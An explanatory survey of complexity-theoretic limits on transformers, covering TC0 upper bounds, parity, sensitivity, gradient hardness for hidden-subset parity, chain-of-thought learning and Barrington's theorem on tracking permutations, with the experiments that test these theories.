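# What transformers can and cannot learn to reason about: the theory and its tests

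## How theorists study what transformers can do

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions by attention, a kind of weighted averaging. Essentially all large language models are transformers, and they now do a lot of work that looks like reasoning. Computer scientists have therefore tried to prove which problems a transformer can solve at all, which it can learn from examples, and which it can still solve when the problems are longer than the ones it trained on. Their tools come mainly from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. Researchers can test the theories' predictions about particular problems, such as multiplying long numbers or finding a path through a network, by training small transformers on them.

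### From tokens to an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends on the token's position in the sequence. An input of n tokens becomes n vectors, and it stays n vectors through every layer.

A layer has two parts. In the attention part, the network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices, fixed since training, to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j and divides by the square root of the key's length, which gives a score s_j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

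weight of j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i then receives the weighted average of all the values, and the network multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the vector already at i. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, shifts the result, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the original vector.

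In a single pass, the network runs through all its layers and converts the final position's vector into one output token. A language model appends that token to its input and runs the whole network again to get the next one. Each position in such a model attends only to itself and earlier positions. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens that the model writes before its answer and can read in later passes.

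Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe a transformer by its resources: layers, heads, vector length, bits of numerical precision, and tokens of chain of thought. Input length is not one of them, because the same weights can process ten tokens or ten thousand. The number of layers is also fixed, so a single pass performs no more consecutive steps on a long problem than on a short one, and most of the known limits follow from this.

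### Three questions about one small task

In the problem theorists call majority, the task is to decide whether a list of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros. The list has odd length so that there can be no tie.

Expressivity concerns whether some setting of the weights solves the problem, whether or not training would find it. One layer with one head is enough for majority. The network represents each one as +1 and each zero as −1, and its query and key matrices are zero, so all scores are equal and each of the n positions gets weight 1/n. The attention average is then (ones − zeros)/n, which is positive exactly when there are more ones than zeros, so the output step only has to check the sign. With six ones and five zeros, the average is 1/11, or about 0.09. This works at every length, provided the network can tell 1/n from zero, which takes roughly log₂ n binary places. A proof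 that exhibits a working network in this way is called a construction. An upper bound proves that transformers of a given kind can solve only problems in some class.

Learnability concerns whether training on a reasonable amount of data finds weights that work. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the examples, and it can settle anywhere the error is low. Suppose a network must find the majority symbol in a list of ones and zeros, and nine out of ten symbols in every training list are alike. A network that reads only five symbols and picks the more common one is then right about 99% of the time, so only about one list in a hundred distinguishes it from a network that averages all the symbols. It would do equally well in-distribution, on new lists from the same source, but little better than guessing on a list of 51 ones and 50 zeros.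 Lists of coin flips are better to train on. In a list of 101 flips, any single symbol agrees with the majority about 54% of the time, so a small step that gives each symbol a little weight in the right direction already reduces the error. The number of examples that training needs to reach a given accuracy, called its sample complexity, depends on where the examples come from as well as on the problem.

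Length generalisation concerns instances longer than any in the training data. Suppose the lists are well chosen but never exceed 21 symbols, and the network learns a separate positional vector for each position. Training never adjusts the vector for position 22, so the attention scores there can be anything, and a network that is always correct up to length 21 can fail at 25. This network and the one that averages perform identically on the training data, so only the architecture and the training procedure can favour one over the other. Theorists have tried to determine which solutions the architecture and training procedure favour, for example with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers.

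### Three classes of circuit

Theorists measure how hard a problem is for a transformer by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops, and each input length n has its own circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output, which measures running time if all the gates work in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better basis for comparison than the older ranking of languages by grammars and automata, because automata read symbols in order and update a state, whereas a transformer works on all positions at once for a fixed number of rounds. In the three circuit classes discussed here, size grows at most polynomially in n.

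AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Adding two binary numbers is in AC0, even though people usually do it one column at a time, carrying from right to left. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. A circuit can check all the possible starting columns at once with AND gates, then combine the results with a single OR gate.

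TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. These gates output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The majority problem is in TC0 because one gate solves it, but complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger.

NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of n but limits AND and OR gates to two inputs. Its standard example is evaluating a logical formula whose variables have been filled in, such as (1 OR 0) AND NOT (0 OR 0). A well-balanced formula of n symbols is a tree about log₂ n levels high, which the circuit evaluates level by level from the bottom. If the formula is lopsided, its tree can be rearranged first. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1, but it is unknown whether NC1 contains any others.

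A problem's circuit class does not determine whether transformers will learn to solve it. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the sampling of their data, its format and the optimisation method, and still could not get transformers to generalise multi-digit arithmetic to problems with more steps. For addition, at least, the circuit class cannot be the cause, because the carry rule is in AC0 and transformers can express rules of the "some column, every column" kind, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note from work by Barceló and colleagues (2024). Yuan and colleagues nonetheless list multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth network cannot compute, which the carry rule shows is wrong. It is a common mistake to treat a failure to learn or generalise as a limit on what the architecture can represent.

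### Why a single pass stays inside TC0

The central upper bound is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose numbers have on the order of log n bits, can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the result to several papers, including Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) and Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2025), which covers softmax attention. The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit that does the same thing.

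1. Count the bits. Layers, heads and vector length are constants, so everything the network holds at one position fits in some constant multiple of log n bits.
2. Turn local calculations into tables. A circuit can store any function of k bits as a table of 2^k rows, with an AND gate for each row and an OR gate over the rows. If k is c·log₂ n, the table has n^c rows, which is a polynomial number, and its depth does not grow. Such tables handle the queries, keys and values, the feed-forward part, and the score for any one pair of positions.
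3. Copy the tables. There are n positions and n² pairs, so polynomially many copies suffice, and because they work in parallel the depth stays the same.
4. Add. The denominator of the softmax and the weighted average are both sums of n numbers, and here AND and OR gates no longer suffice, since anyone who could add n numbers in AC0 could also solve majority there. Majority gates can do it. With some constant inputs as padding, a majority gate tests whether at least k of its bits are 1, a row of such gates counts the ones in each binary column, and a fixed number of further levels combines the column counts into the total. Division of one rounded number by another is a table again.
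5. Stack the layers. Each layer has become a block of constant depth and polynomial size. A network of L layers gives L blocks, and because L does not depend on n, neither does the total depth.

The result is a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit with majority gates, the kind of circuit that defines TC0. The word "uniform" in Chiang's title means that one simple procedure produces the circuit for every input length. This requirement is natural because a transformer uses the same weights at every length.

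### What the theorems idealise

Step 4 is the only place where the proof needs majority gates, and small changes to the model of attention remove the need for them. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these variants. If the network keeps a fixed number of bits however long the input, the bound drops from TC0 to AC0, and majority becomes impossible. The averaging network no longer works because it depends on weights of 1/n, and a network with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over an ever longer list. If the network instead uses unique hard attention, in which each head picks the single highest-scoring position, the bound is again AC0, even with unlimited precision, because a head that copies from one position never averages anything. Yuan and colleagues state that transformers with finite precision cannot represent majority. That is true for a fixed number of bits and for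 unique hard attention, but softmax attention can easily compute majority with log n bits, the precision that most of the theory assumes.

Assumptions can also raise the bound. Allowing arbitrary real numbers inside the network makes it considerably more powerful, though theorists mostly regard this as unrealistic. A chain of thought adds power without requiring such numbers, since with polynomially many intermediate tokens a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

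The problems a transformer can solve also depend on its width, the length of its vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof by Li and colleagues (2024) that transformers capture all of TC0 if this length can grow polynomially with the input. Real models have vectors of a fixed length, so TC0 is an upper bound that they may not reach. A problem's membership in TC0 therefore does not by itself show that a given network can solve it.

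The least realistic assumption is probably unbounded input. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum. An enormous lookup table can solve every problem on inputs up to any fixed length, so the theorems exclude only a single network that is right at all lengths. The assumption of constant depth raises the same difficulty, and there it matters more in practice. A reader commenting on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, asked why theorists assume constant depth when each new model has more layers than the last. The reply conceded that asymptotic statements are hard to match to real systems, and added that a shallow model today still has hundreds of layers. The base-2 logarithm of 256,000 is about 18, so a network with hundreds of layers has room for several layers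 per level of an NC1 circuit at any input length it will receive. A limit that is plain in a four-layer network may therefore never show in a large one.

Finally, the theorems concern worst-case inputs, so a network that errs on one list in a million has not solved majority. Suppose a network computes the average correctly but cannot tell anything smaller than a thousandth from zero. In random lists of about 10,000 symbols, one symbol typically leads the other by around 100, giving an average of 0.01, which the network can detect. The lead falls below 10, and the average below a thousandth, in about 8% of lists. If the network guesses on those, it is right about 96% of the time overall. It would look nearly perfect on a benchmark of random lists, even though it fails in the theorist's sense. Conversely, a construction that works on every input may describe weights that training never finds.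 Several theories try to correct for one or another of these idealisations, and researchers have compared seven of them on the same nineteen tasks.

### The conjecture underneath

The proof that a single pass stays in TC0 requires no unproved assumptions. The conclusion people usually draw from it, that a single pass cannot evaluate arbitrary logical formulas, depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. Formula evaluation is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by a conversion simple enough for TC0. If formula evaluation were in TC0, all of NC1 would be too.

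Some limits can be proved without the conjecture. Uniform TC0 is contained in LOGSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory, and a classical theorem shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more. One network with fixed weights, logarithmic precision and an easily computed positional encoding therefore cannot, in a single pass, decide the truth of every formula with "for all" and "there exists" in it, a problem as hard as any that polynomial memory can solve. This proof requires the same network to handle inputs of every length. Fortnow instead treats each retrained, larger model as a new circuit, with no simple rule that leads from one to the next. He notes that for circuits without such a rule, theorists cannot even show that constant depth with majority gates cannot solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems far harder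 than formula evaluation. He would find it incredibly surprising if TC0 contained NEXP, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 seems to have still been open at the start of December 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, lists it as unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing the same month, list as open whether TC0 equals the whole of polynomial time, which a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 would have settled. AI systems then began to solve long-standing problems in the field. Fortnow's index of one company's results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has dozens of entries in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, but judging by their titles, none settles the conjecture. The index is only modest evidence because it covers a single company, but no later announcement seems to have changed the position.

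A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 may be closer than the gap between the classes suggests. The best known lower bound says that a threshold circuit (one built from gates like the majority gate) of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^−d) wires to decide whether the number of ones in a list is even, with c about 2.41. That is n^1.07 at depth 3 and about n^1.00015 at depth 10, barely more than one wire per input. Chen and Tell (2019) proved that TC0 and NC1 would be separate if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c greater than 1. The natural-proofs barrier is an obstacle to such a proof. The usual way to prove that small circuits cannot compute something is to find a property that most functions have and that no function with a small circuit has. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, and cryptographers have candidates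 for pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute. Either those candidates are insecure, or the proof needs a less usual method.

Widely held conjectures sometimes turn out false. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October 2026), OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption on which complexity theorists had based many other hardness results. Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis may still be true but need new support. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would have a similar effect here. Transformers would stay inside TC0, but theorists would need another reason, such as fixed width or what training can find, why a single pass should fail to evaluate a formula.

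## Parity: deciding whether the number of ones is even

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. The string 1011 has three, so its parity is odd, and changing any one of its symbols makes it even. A program can solve the problem by reading from left to right and remembering a single bit, which it flips at every 1. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence in this way, learned parity easily in experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) and also solved it on strings longer than those in training. Transformers usually fail, and the upper bound on a single pass does not explain why, because parity is in TC0.

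In a harder version, only a hidden set of k of the string's n bits counts. The set is the same in every example, and the network has to work out from the examples which positions are in it. If positions 1, 2 and 4 count, then 01010 has even parity, because those positions hold 0, 1 and 1.

### Why hard attention cannot compute parity

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with unique hard attention, in which each head copies from the highest-scoring position, can compute parity at every input length. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the network ignores nearly all the others.

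A first-layer head at the last position, which holds an end marker, has the same query for every input. Each of the other positions therefore has one possible score if its bit is 0 and another if its bit is 1. If the position with the highest possible score has its bit set to the value that gives that score, the head attends only to that position, whatever the other bits are.

There are heads at all n positions, though, and each may attend to a different bit. Hahn therefore lists the top m positions for each head, where m is a constant, and sets a random share of the bits, say a tenth, to random values. Each listed position then has a 5% chance of getting the value that maximises its score. If at least one does, the head can only attend to positions on its list. With m = 200, the chance that none does is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. In a long enough string, a few heads would still not be limited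 to their lists. But once Hahn has also fixed the bits that affect unusually many heads, whether one head is limited depends on only a limited number of others. The Lovász local lemma, a standard result in probability, then guarantees that some choice of fixed bits limits every head to its list.

Every vector in the first layer now depends on a bounded number of bits. Repeating the argument removes the layers one by one, until the final output depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with n. At least 90% of the bits are still free (the proof works for any share below 100%), so in a long enough string, some free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

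The argument does not apply to a problem such as checking that a string is all ones. One head can detect a zero, and setting a single bit to 0 determines both the correct answer and the network's. Parity is different because it remains undetermined until every bit is fixed. In 1984, Furst, Saxe and Sipser fixed inputs in a similar way to prove that parity is not in AC0.

### A soft-attention network that works

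Softmax attention can average over all positions, so fixing a few bits does not make it ignore the rest. Parity is in TC0 because a circuit with majority gates can count the ones and look up whether the count is even. This does not by itself show that a transformer can compute parity, but Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built one that does, with two layers and two heads.

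Suppose the input is a start marker followed by seven bits, three of which are ones. There are n = 8 positions, numbered from 0, and k = 3 ones. In the first layer, a head with equal weights computes the average k/n = 3/8 and passes it to every position. The positional encoding supplies position i with i/n. The feed-forward part then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

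which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so it marks position 3. In the second layer, two heads at the start marker read the marks. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's. The difference is positive exactly when the marked position is odd, and so when the number of ones is odd.

The network was right on every test string, at lengths up to 1,000, but by a small margin. If n is even, the final difference is at most 2/n². With a moderate setting of the second layer's weights, the network gives "odd" a probability of 50.6% in the example, and 50.00004% at 1,000 positions. Hahn also proved that changing one symbol moves the output of a plain softmax transformer by an amount of order 1/n at most, so some shrinkage is unavoidable. Real transformers, however, include layer normalisation,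 which subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the standard deviation. This can enlarge a difference of a millionth to full size. But programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the common value of 0.00001, the vector can grow by a factor of 316 at most, which is not enough to offset the shrinkage on very long strings.

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as the hand-built network, then tried many other settings, but none learned parity. They also varied the one weight in the hand-built network that produces the count. Its correct value is 1, and the loss (the error that training reduces) oscillates rapidly on either side. With 500 ones in the string, a weight of 1.002 gives a count of 501 and flips the answer, and a weight of 1.004 gives 502, which happens to make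 the answer right again. Gradient descent changes the weights according to the local slope of the loss, and here the slope does not indicate where the solution lies.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is similarly fragile, so the problem with that weight is not specific to one construction. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the correct answer for a string, averaged over all 2^n strings of length n.

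There are eight three-bit strings. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so every string has sensitivity 3 and the average is 3. For majority, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. Each of the other six has sensitivity 2. In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority to 0, while flipping the 0 leaves it at 1. The average is 12/8, or 1.5. The gap widens with length, since the average sensitivity of parity is n and that of majority grows only like √n. At 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

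A transformer has trouble reaching high sensitivity because attention dilutes the influence of each bit. If the weights stay the same size as strings get longer and layer normalisation amplifies only moderately, the sensitivity on nearly all strings grows no faster than log n. To reach a sensitivity of n, a network needs larger weights or stronger amplification as strings get longer. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of a vector's entries, so it amplifies strongly only when they are almost equal. Small random changes to the weights increase that spread, so the amplification falls sharply and most of the sensitivity disappears.

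Hahn and Rofin turned this into a bound on sharpness. Add a random vector of length ρ to the network's weights and record the average squared change in its output. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then for any ρ, however small, this change on long enough strings is at least about

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that becomes tiny in wide networks. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority it falls towards zero, so the theorem predicts no difficulty. The theorem requires vectors more than twelve times as long as the network has layers, and ordinary language models satisfy this easily. Weights that compute parity therefore sit at the bottom of a very narrow pit in the loss, known as a sharp minimum, and almost any step away from the bottom ruins the answer on long strings.

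This also explains why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Training stops near a minimum but never exactly on it. Even if the minimum itself solves parity at every length, an error in the weights that is harmless at 20 bits causes wrong answers at some greater length.

Hahn and Rofin trained networks on parity, majority and two easier functions, at lengths from 4 to 30. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on part of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by random functions. The networks' answers on the remaining strings had lower average sensitivity than the true functions, so the bias toward low sensitivity affects a transformer's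 predictions on unseen inputs as well as what it can fit.

The theorem does not give the length at which a particular change to the weights makes the transformer fail. It covers only transformers in which every position attends to the whole string, unlike those in language models. It describes the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes across it. Within these limits, it also applies to other problems whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists multiplication, finding the median and deciding whether a path exists in a network among them.

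### When only some of the bits count

A small hidden subset is hard to find because of the gradient, which training uses to update the weights. Sensitivity does not explain the difficulty. If only three of 256 positions affect the answer, the average sensitivity is 3, however long the input is, so the theorem on sharp minima predicts no difficulty.

Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Let f(x) be the network's output on a string x and h(x) the correct answer. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient is

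average of f(x)·∇f(x) − average of h(x)·∇f(x)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Only the second average depends on which subset is the right one, and it measures how strongly h correlates with ∇f. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) obtained the following bound from this:

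variance of the gradient over all possible subsets ≤ F² / number of possible subsets

Here F² is a bound on the average squared length of ∇f. With three hidden positions out of 64, there are 41,664 subsets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no more than 1/200 of F, which is weak but usable. With 32 hidden positions, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets, and that part is less than a billionth of F. An average over N fresh examples has a random error of roughly F/√N, so training would need something like 10^18 examples to distinguish that part of the gradient from the error.

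The bound holds for any network that learns from averaged gradients, not just transformers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the resulting hardness theorems from an infinite supply of data to finite samples. If k grows in proportion to n and the number of samples is exponential in n, no method that makes a polynomial number of gradient queries does noticeably better than always outputting 0. The theorem allows an exponentially small error in each gradient, chosen to hinder learning as much as possible, which is harsher than ordinary rounding. The guarantee is much weaker for polynomially many samples. It begins to separate learning with worked steps from learning without them at about n^11 samples, which for 64 bits is more than the number of different strings.

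The hidden subset is still easy to find by other means. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per position for whether that position counts. A few more than n examples usually determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about n³ steps. Elimination combines individual examples, which a network that receives only an average over examples cannot easily do.

The bound doesn't show that ordinary parity, in which every bit counts, is hard to learn, because there is only one possible subset. Even so, a network that reads all but one of the bits does no better than guessing, since the missing bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. So parity offers none of the small improvements that let training make progress on majority.

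### Learning from written steps

Worked steps reduce both difficulties. If a network writes the running parity after each bit, every new token depends on only two earlier ones, the previous running parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is. When they trained a transformer to write these steps, sharpness was still low at lengths of around 300. The gradient also becomes informative, because the network has to find only two positions for each token instead of k positions at once, and 64 positions contain only 2,016 pairs.

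Kim and Suzuki arrange the steps as a tree. For a hidden subset of eight bits, the network first writes the parities of four pairs, then two parities of those results, and then the answer, seven new tokens in all. Their transformer has one layer, and its attention scores depend only on position. The feed-forward part turns the average of two bits into their parity. Each bit is +1 or −1, so two equal bits average to +1 or −1, and the output is +1. Two different bits average to 0, and the output is −1. The network therefore only has to learn which tokens each position should attend to.

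Attention is uniform at the start of training. Under teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier steps when it computes each token. The gradient for a token then contains, for each pair of earlier tokens, the average over the examples of the product of all three. This product is always 1 for the correct pair, but for any other pair it varies from string to string and averages to nearly zero. With slightly more than n² examples, up to a constant factor, these averages distinguish the correct pair for every token, and Kim and Suzuki proved that one large gradient update is enough to learn any hidden subset.

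Without teacher forcing, the network has to build on its own early steps, which are wrong at first. Kim and Suzuki use extra random strings, which need no labels, to test whether each level of the tree is producing informative output. If a level is not, a filter sets everything above it to zero. With this filter, and with weights rounded to whole numbers, the network learns one level per update. Learning the parity of a 32-bit subset takes five updates, and the number of examples is of the same order as before.

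They tested less idealised versions on 64-bit strings with hidden subsets of 8, 16 and 32 bits, using 100,000 examples and small gradient steps. With 32 hidden bits, a model trained only on the final answers did no better than a constant guess, and extra layers did not help. Another model was trained to match the correct steps but built each step on its own earlier output, without the filter. It improved on the steps but never on the answer, and eventually became unstable. The models with teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem. The unaided model's failure shows that correct steps in the training data are not enough if early errors spoil the later ones.

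*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain that adds one hidden bit at a time. For the string 01010 with hidden positions 1, 2 and 4, the chain is 0, 1, 0, which is the first hidden bit, the parity of the first two and the parity of all three. A one-layer transformer can represent the solution without the chain, but if the network is small and training passes over the data a fixed number of times, learning it takes a number of examples exponential in k, the number of hidden positions. The proof relies on the fact that training keeps information about past examples only in the weights. If the strings have n bits, a learner with room for much less than n × k bits cannot keep track of enough examples to identify the hidden positions. (Gaussian elimination avoids this by storing about n examples of n bits each.) With the chain, about n examples are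 enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Wen and colleagues divide the successful training into three phases. In the first phase, attention is uniform, so the feed-forward part receives a blend of all the earlier tokens. Given the current running parity, the next hidden bit is the only earlier token that correlates with the next token, and the feed-forward weights learn this correlation. In the second, the correlation raises the attention score of that bit's position until nearly all the attention weight falls there. In the third, the feed-forward part learns to combine the running parity with the bit that attention retrieved. Without the chain, the first phase cannot begin, because no single bit correlates with the answer when k is more than 1.

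The theorems for learning with steps assume that k, the number of hidden bits, lies between n/log⁵n and n/log⁴n, where n is the length of the string. A hidden subset of 100 bits would then require strings several million bits long. The experiments used ordinary transformers and far shorter strings, so they are better regarded as separate evidence than as a test of the theorems. On 30-bit strings with one to four hidden bits, the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with k when the network was trained only on answers, and far more slowly when it was also trained on the chain of steps. On 100-bit strings, a network with one layer and one head failed to learn four or more hidden bits from ten million examples without the chain, but with the chain it learned every subset size tested, from 20 to 100.

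Repeated passes over the data narrow the gap between training with and without steps. Wen and colleagues trained transformers without steps on 10,000 examples, using 20-bit strings with six hidden bits. After 1,000 passes, nearly every combination of layers and heads reached perfect accuracy on new strings. With steps, five passes were enough. A four-layer network also learned the problem without steps from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. This fits the gradient argument, because in a small, fixed set of examples the parities of different subsets are no longer exactly uncorrelated, so the bound showing that the gradient is uninformative does not fully hold. The exponential difficulty therefore applies to training that sees each example only a few times, and the results do not rule out transformers learning hidden subsets from answers alone.

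There is less evidence from real text. On school mathematics problems, attention in the language model Qwen2-7B was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions than when it gave only the final answers. One would expect this from the analysis, but the comparison does not measure how many examples a language model needs.

### Small transformers and eight bits

The most recent parity experiments are in Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which compares the predictions of several theories with the results of one standard training procedure. Each network had four layers and vectors of length 256 and was trained for 2,048 steps on batches of 256 examples. Strings had between 8 and 256 bits, and the training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples. Each case was run five times from different random starting points.

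At 8 bits, with 65,536 examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Each of the 256 possible strings appeared about 256 times in the training set, and the network had roughly three million weights, enough to store the 256 answers as a table. The failure therefore cannot be due to a lack of data or a limit on what the architecture can represent. Altabaa and colleagues point out that theories that classify parity as hard because hard attention or C-RASP cannot express it get the outcome right for the wrong reason.

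They suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. For long strings it probably does, but it is a less convincing explanation at 8 bits. The theorem on sharp minima concerns strings of unlimited length, and Hahn and Rofin trained networks that did fit parity at 25 bits, although they discarded the runs that failed. The two groups used different positional encodings and loss functions, and only the 2026 networks restricted each position to itself and earlier ones. Altabaa and colleagues also used only one learning rate, 0.001. The 8-bit result therefore shows that one reasonable procedure failed, perhaps because partial solutions to parity do not reduce the error. A different procedure might well have succeeded.

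Altabaa and colleagues count a problem as solved at a given length if a single run gets at least 90% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. By that standard, transformers learned the parity of hidden subsets of two or three bits at every length up to 256, but from 64 bits on, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. The problem is easy by the measures of both expressivity and sensitivity, so neither explains why so many runs failed. The gradient bound explains the failures at least roughly, since the number of possible pairs grows from 28 at 8 bits to 2,016 at 64 and 32,640 at 256, and the part of the gradient that identifies the right pair shrinks accordingly. The same networks reliably learned to compute the AND or OR of a few hidden bits, where each bit on its own correlates with the answer.

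Altabaa and colleagues also tested five language models released between 2024 and early 2026 on parity, giving each a description of the task and three solved examples. None could reliably solve 128-bit strings without intermediate reasoning. When GPT-5, one of the five, was allowed to reason before answering, it solved parity at every length up to 128 bits. This agrees with the work on written steps, although the proofs concern networks trained on parity chains and GPT-5 received no such training in the experiment. It may have used a general method of counting in writing.

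## Tracking swaps and evaluating logical formulas

Unlike parity, tracking where five objects end up after a long series of rearrangements depends on order. So does evaluating a nested formula of true and false statements, because the inner parts have to be evaluated first. Both problems seem to need many sequential steps. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every length in a single pass.

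### A short instance of each

Five objects start in the order ABCDE. One move exchanges the objects in places 1 and 4, which gives DBCAE. A second move then sends the object in place 3 to place 5 and shifts the last two objects one place to the left, which gives DBAEC. Making the same two moves in the opposite order gives EBDAC instead. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a program that reads the moves one at a time has to store one of 120 values.

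Many processors working at once can track the objects faster than one processor following the moves in order. Two successive moves might together send the object in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, whatever the objects are. A processor can therefore combine two neighbouring moves into one without knowing what came before them. Each round of combining halves the number of moves, so eight become four, then two, then one. In general, n moves take about log₂ n rounds, which puts the problem in NC1.

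The formula 1 AND (NOT (0 OR (NOT 1))) can be evaluated one step at a time from the inside out: NOT 1 is 0, 0 OR 0 is 0, NOT 0 is 1, and 1 AND 1 is 1. It can also be evaluated in parallel, because NOT always flips its input, while "0 OR" and "1 AND" always leave it unchanged. In the same order, the operations are flip, keep, flip, keep. Two processors can each combine one adjacent pair into a flip, and the two flips cancel, so the innermost 1 is the result. Combining pairs repeatedly in this way can evaluate a lopsided formula in about log₂ n rounds.

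### Barrington's theorem

David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects through a series of moves is NC1-complete. Evaluating logical formulas is also NC1-complete. Barrington's proof converts a formula into a series of moves that returns every object to its starting place if the formula is false and leaves the objects in a different order if it is true.

A single variable x becomes a conditional move, which happens if x is 1 and not if x is 0. The translation of x AND y uses two moves. P shifts every object one place to the right and brings the last one to the front. Q sends the object in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The series is:

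1. Make P if x is 1.
2. Make Q if y is 1.
3. Undo P if x is 1.
4. Undo Q if y is 1.

If x is 0, only Q and its reversal take place, so nothing changes. If y is 0, the same is true of P and its reversal. If both are 1, ABCDE becomes EABCD, then ACEDB, then CEDBA and finally DCAEB. Together, the four moves form a single cycle through all five places, as P and Q each do. Renumbering the places turns any such cycle into any other, so the whole series can replace P or Q when the formula is part of a larger one. NOT requires one fixed move at the end that undoes this cycle, so that the objects return to their places when the original formula is true. OR can be built from AND and NOT.

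Each AND uses the series for each of its two halves twice, once forwards and once in reverse, so each level of nesting makes the series at most four times as long. A formula with c·log₂ n levels becomes a series of at most n^(2c) moves, which is polynomial in n. Each move depends on one variable, so even an AC0 circuit can do the translation. A TC0 circuit that could follow five objects could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

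The proof needs five objects because the four-part series must have some effect at every level of nesting. With three objects, the series can produce only rotations, which cancel each other at the next level. With four objects, the cancellation happens one level later. For three objects, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a method that takes a fixed number of layers. It counts the swaps modulo 2 and the rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of a rotation when the number of swaps so far is odd.

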